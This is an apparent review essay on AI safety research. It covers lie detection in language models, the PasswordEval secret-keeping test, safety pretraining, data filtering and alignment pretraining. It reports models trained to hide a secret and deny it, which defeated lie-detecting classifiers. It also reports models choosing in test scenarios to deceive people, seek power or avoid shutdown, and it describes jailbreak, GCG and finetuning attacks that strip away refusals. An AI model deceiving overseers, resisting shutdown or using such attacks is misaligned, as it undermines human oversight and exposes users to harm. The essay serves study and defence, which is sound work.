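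In a test reported in the appendix, adding "You are a helpful and cautious assistant" to GPT-4o-mini's system prompt changed the features so little that a classifier could detect the addition only 54% of the time. This suggests that harmless changes to a system prompt need not cause false alarms.

QueRE performed best at telling models apart, which matters if a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper one. It separated Llama models of different sizes almost perfectly, and it distinguished GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998. It could also detect quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. For 4-bit and 32-bit versions of the same Llama model, the AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that quantized models score almost the same as the originals on standard benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks a poor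 check for quantization. An auditor using QueRE would still need access to a genuine copy of the model to train the classifier.

A classifier for predicting mistakes can also work on a new dataset or model, though it scores lower than one trained there. For the largest Llama model, a classifier trained on SQuAD scored 0.90 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.95 for one trained on Natural Questions. A classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.79 on SQuAD, compared with 0.89 for one trained on SQuAD. Moving a classifier from the 3-billion-parameter Llama to the 8-billion one gave 0.84 instead of 0.95. Both datasets consist of factual questions with short answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well a classifier would transfer to a different kind of task, such as programming.

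### Newer tests

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 are now old models. *Pinocchio* (2026) predicts mistakes differently, by training a small separate model to judge a black-box model's answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the confidence that the models themselves expressed. Most of the signal remained when the small model was given the answer without the question. QueRE's scores come from a different test set, so the 0.88 doesn't show which method is better, but it does show that good predictions are possible without 50 follow-up questions.

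More recently, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*. One of them, a close relative of QueRE, feeds a model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated follow-up questions into a linear classifier. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie about trivia. This is a good sign for using QueRE to detect deception in current models.

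The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something. One treated the user as a woman, using feminine word endings in French, but denied knowing the user's gender. On these models, the follow-up classifier's median balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, and its AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

The classifier also did badly when the gender secret came from a prompt rather than from training. So at least part of the problem was that the classifier had learned from lies about science questions, and this kind of lie was unfamiliar. QueRE's own experiments on hidden instructions don't include a test of this sort. A judge model that read the 13 models' reasoning did much better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected these models for showing their hidden beliefs in their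 reasoning.

### Keeping a secret behind a password

Sam has also studied whether models obey legitimate system prompts. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces PasswordEval, a test built from 500 invented scenarios. In each, the system prompt gives the model a password and a secret, such as the key ingredient of an award-winning dish, and tells it to reveal the secret only to a user who gives the password. The team sent one request with the right password and one without it, and a program checked the replies for the exact secret and password.

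| Model | Kept the secret and password from users without the password | Revealed the secret to users with the password |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% |

The strongest models of the time almost never granted access to users without the right password, but they often refused users who had it. The paper's discussion section describes the weakness as trouble denying access, but the results in its table contradict this for direct requests.

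The team then wrapped the requests in a jailbreak, a text designed to make a model break its rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash had correctly handled every direct request without the password, but with the jailbreak it handled only 40.4% of them correctly. GPT-4o still disclosed nothing to users without the password, but it answered only 37.8% of those who had it. In longer conversations that required between two and ten passwords in order, most models did worse as the number of passwords grew.

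Letting a model reason before it answered made little difference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often repeated the password in its reasoning summary even when its final answer didn't reveal it. Sam and colleagues recommend leaving the check to ordinary software outside the model, and perhaps not giving the model the secret at all.

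## Whether and when a model should see harmful text

The models in *Safety Pretraining* trained on rewritten harmful text from the beginning. In their 2026 follow-up, Sam and colleagues tested whether starting later works better. Other researchers disagree with the approach itself. Some would remove harmful text, some would leave a little in, and some think neither removing nor rewriting it is enough.

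### When to begin

Sam and colleagues kept the earlier model size and training budget and varied when the safety measures began. One model trained on rewritten text, refusals and tagged unsafe text throughout pretraining. Others started on only safe data and either switched to that mixture after 20% or 60% of pretraining or never switched.

Under ordinary sampling, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were usually the safest. The model that never switched was the least safe base model, in line with the 2025 result for training on score-0 text alone. The differences were clearest after benign finetuning, when the model that switched at 20% did best. With SafeBeam, which uses the harmfulness tag to discard risky continuations, switching from the start was usually best.

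The team also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model is likely to begin its reply with "Sure". Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to this attack. With SafeBeam, the 20% and 60% starts resisted it much better than the 0% start, the reverse of SafeBeam's usual pattern.

General ability hardly changed:

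| Start of the safety measures | Tokens left to train on | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, because very early safety data may teach it only shallow rules. For SafeBeam, they think an early start helps because the model has longer to associate the tag with harmful text. They supported this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates safe from unsafe texts using the model's internal activations, which worked best on models trained with tags from the start. But this doesn't explain the GCG result, and the models on which the probe worked best were not the safest under ordinary sampling.

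A larger problem is that starting earlier also means training on more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. That rules out the explanation that more is simply better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when the model sees it. Separating timing from quantity would require giving several models the same number of safety tokens at different stages.

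### Removing technical knowledge

The best evidence for filtering concerns a narrower kind of text, biology relevant to weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning this material. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set. A weaker version did the same for most of training, but in the final stage a classifier restored flagged documents that looked harmless.

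The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. A model could score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%, respectively.

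O'Brien and colleagues then finetuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Finetuning on Wikipedia text did not raise their biology scores. The same finetuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

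Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood finetuning and a supplied passage together. In an announcement by the University of Oxford, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after more training. That is too strong, because finetuning did raise the scores.

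In autumn 2026, the paper's lead author became more critical of it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had painted a "too rosy picture" and wrote that filtering alone cannot secure a model whose weights anyone can download. The paper had argued in 2025 that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could run the same search. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake based on the chatbots of the time. He points out that he can write code himself but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments.

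A model might also work out what the filter removed. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues tested this with small models in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Training text could warn that a drug leads to heart failure, but the filter removed every sentence that started from heart failure and named a drug to cause it. After benign finetuning, the models still complied with 43.2% of harmful requests. They had apparently learned from harmless examples how to reverse such statements. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought compliance close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

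This shows that removing harmful statements can leave the harmful knowledge recoverable, but not how often that happens in practice. In the artificial world, a model can recover the knowledge by reversing one sentence, whereas building a weapon takes many difficult steps. *Deep Ignorance* also removed most text on a topic, including facts a model might reason from. Its models were too weak to test whether a much more capable one could infer what was missing.

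### Learning from bad and good examples

Other researchers argue for leaving some offensive text as it is. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows the models' toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups.

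| Method applied after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts some of the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes. The forum posts made the base model more toxic, but they also made the toxicity easier to remove. The explanation proposed by Li, Chen and colleagues depends on how a network stores concepts. If it has more concepts than dimensions, their directions must overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as

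$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. A value of 0 means that the direction is separate from all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a model that has seen little abuse may store toxicity close to unrelated concepts, so steering away from it would damage them too.

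With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering and predicted ordinary text better, so stronger steering does not by itself explain the benefit. But the gain from supervised finetuning was under two points, and steered toxicity rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. GCG attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the strongly steered 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference that could be chance with 200 prompts. The study kept the posts in their original form, so it supports exposing models to harmful text but not rewriting that text.

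Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead added text about AI systems behaving well. They studied a different kind of harm, in which a model acting as an AI assistant chooses to deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the one trained on unfiltered data began from a *Deep Ignorance* model. They wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option, and generated stories, articles and other documents about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. They generated no documents for the scenarios based on textbooks, so those scenarios test whether the effect carries over to situations the documents didn't cover.

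| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misalignment much more than filtering did. After post-training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Adding them lowered average ability by at most four points. Surprisingly, the model with added bad examples was also better aligned than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to train away, as in the 4chan experiment.

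These are choices between two written options, and a model that picks the right one may still act badly when it has tools and a long task. The comparison with post-training is also somewhat unfair, because the post-training safety data dealt mainly with misuse by people, not with deception or power-seeking by the model.

In these results, adding good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Sam and colleagues started no later than 60% of the way through training, so they did not test whether such a short final stage would be enough on their own measures.

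### Willingness and knowledge

Filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but made models less safe in *Safety Pretraining*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not a propensity such as toxicity or a readiness to comply, which requires no particular facts. To test this, they attacked two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to finetuning attacks on average, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful replies. They did not test the full recipe with rewritten text and refusals, so the results are further evidence against broad filtering but not against rewriting.

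The distinction also limits what Sam's work can show. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model would fulfil harmful requests, and they designed their rewriting to keep the facts, so a low ASR doesn't show that the harmful knowledge is absent. For example, a lesson based on a phishing page may teach a model what makes a phishing email convincing as well as teaching it to refuse to write one. That knowledge would remain if later finetuning weakened the refusal. *Deep Ignorance* tested its main models' knowledge of biology, but they had no instruction tuning, and their scores don't show whether they would refuse anything.

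This would also explain why benign finetuning on school mathematics problems brought back compliance, since the models already had the relevant knowledge and habits, while finetuning on Wikipedia text did not give a model specialised biology it had never learned.

The two approaches are therefore compatible. A developer could remove a narrow body of dangerous technical text but rewrite hateful or violent material, since the facts in it are common and the model's response matters more. Sam and colleagues say their method would probably need additional measures for biological weapons and cybersecurity. Results from the artificial drug world also support this division. Rewriting did worse than filtering there, with compliance after benign finetuning at 62.0% for rewriting and 43.2% for filtering. This makes sense because the harmful answer was itself a fact, which the rewritten text preserved.

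The distinction is not clean, however. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing text about AI made misaligned choices less common, so filtering did change a propensity. Perhaps it worked because discussion of AI, like specialised biology, appears in a fairly small share of documents, while rudeness and violence are spread throughout the data. The ASR is also an imperfect measure of willingness, because failed attempts to comply can lower it. Training models with filtering, rewriting or both, then testing each model for dangerous knowledge and compliance, would show how much of the disagreement the distinction explains.

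### How much post-training can do

A company that keeps its weights private and does not offer finetuning has a fairly strong case for relying on post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, ordinary safety training made the standard model almost as safe on direct requests as the safety-pretrained one. Post-training can also do things that filtering can't, such as stopping a model from using dangerous information in a prompt. Circuit breaking protected both of the *Safety Pretraining* models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked.

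Larger models may benefit less from starting safety training in pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues taught models to insert regular judgements of whether the preceding text was safe. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that practised this in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for one that learned it only in post-training. Post-training alone improved quickly as model size increased from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, although it never caught up. If that trend continues, the advantage of starting earlier could be small in the largest models.

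The advantage was clearer when the team tried to undo the training by finetuning the models on harmful requests and replies. The habit faded sooner when it had been learned only in post-training. After the same attack, the attack success rate was above 75% for the published *Safety Pretraining* model, above 60% for that model with SafeBeam, and 7% for the model that had practised safety judgements throughout. The two models differed in both pretraining data and safety methods, so the gap cannot be attributed to the judgements alone.

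That 7% also depended on two measures by the provider, which mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the attacker's data and began each reply with a token that prompts a safety judgement. Without these measures, the attack success rate was 79.5% after the attack and 20.75% after benign finetuning. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out both, so practising safety judgements in pretraining does not solve the problem for open models.

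### Sam's current view and developers' practice

Sam writes on his MATS mentoring page that there is "growing evidence" for keeping some harmful content in pretraining, because it can help a model reason about harm and become safer after post-training. He wants to find out when this helps and when it hurts. The evidence above supports his view for toxicity and compliance, but it gives no reason to keep detailed technical material on weapons.

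Sam also wants to study data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change how a model behaves. He expects subtler forms of it as more pretraining text comes from other models. Safety pretraining is somewhat exposed to this risk because it uses a language model to rewrite text, and an attacker who tampered with that model could influence a lot of text at once.

MATS describes Sam's work at OpenAI as curating safer training data and monitoring models for harmful behaviour. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, describes a team with related aims. The team wants to detect unsafe behaviour during training and to change pretraining and mid-training so that later alignment works better. The advertisement mentions data curation but does not specify a method, so it is not evidence that OpenAI uses Sam's techniques.

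Companies that release their weights have more reason to act during pretraining, but what they do varies. According to the discussion under O'Brien's post, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered data to limit its new Kimi model's hacking ability, with seemingly weak results on its own tests. Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text of its open model, which has 501 billion parameters, and plans to add filters for individual harms (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

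Beam's refusals came mainly from post-training. Reflection AI trained a separate copy of the model on safety examples, used reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and merged its behaviour into the final model. In the company's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It scored 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI rated the biological risk as limited, reasoning that Beam adds little to what comparable open models already offer. But if someone finetuned away Beam's refusals, as researchers have done with many other models, the virology knowledge would probably remain.
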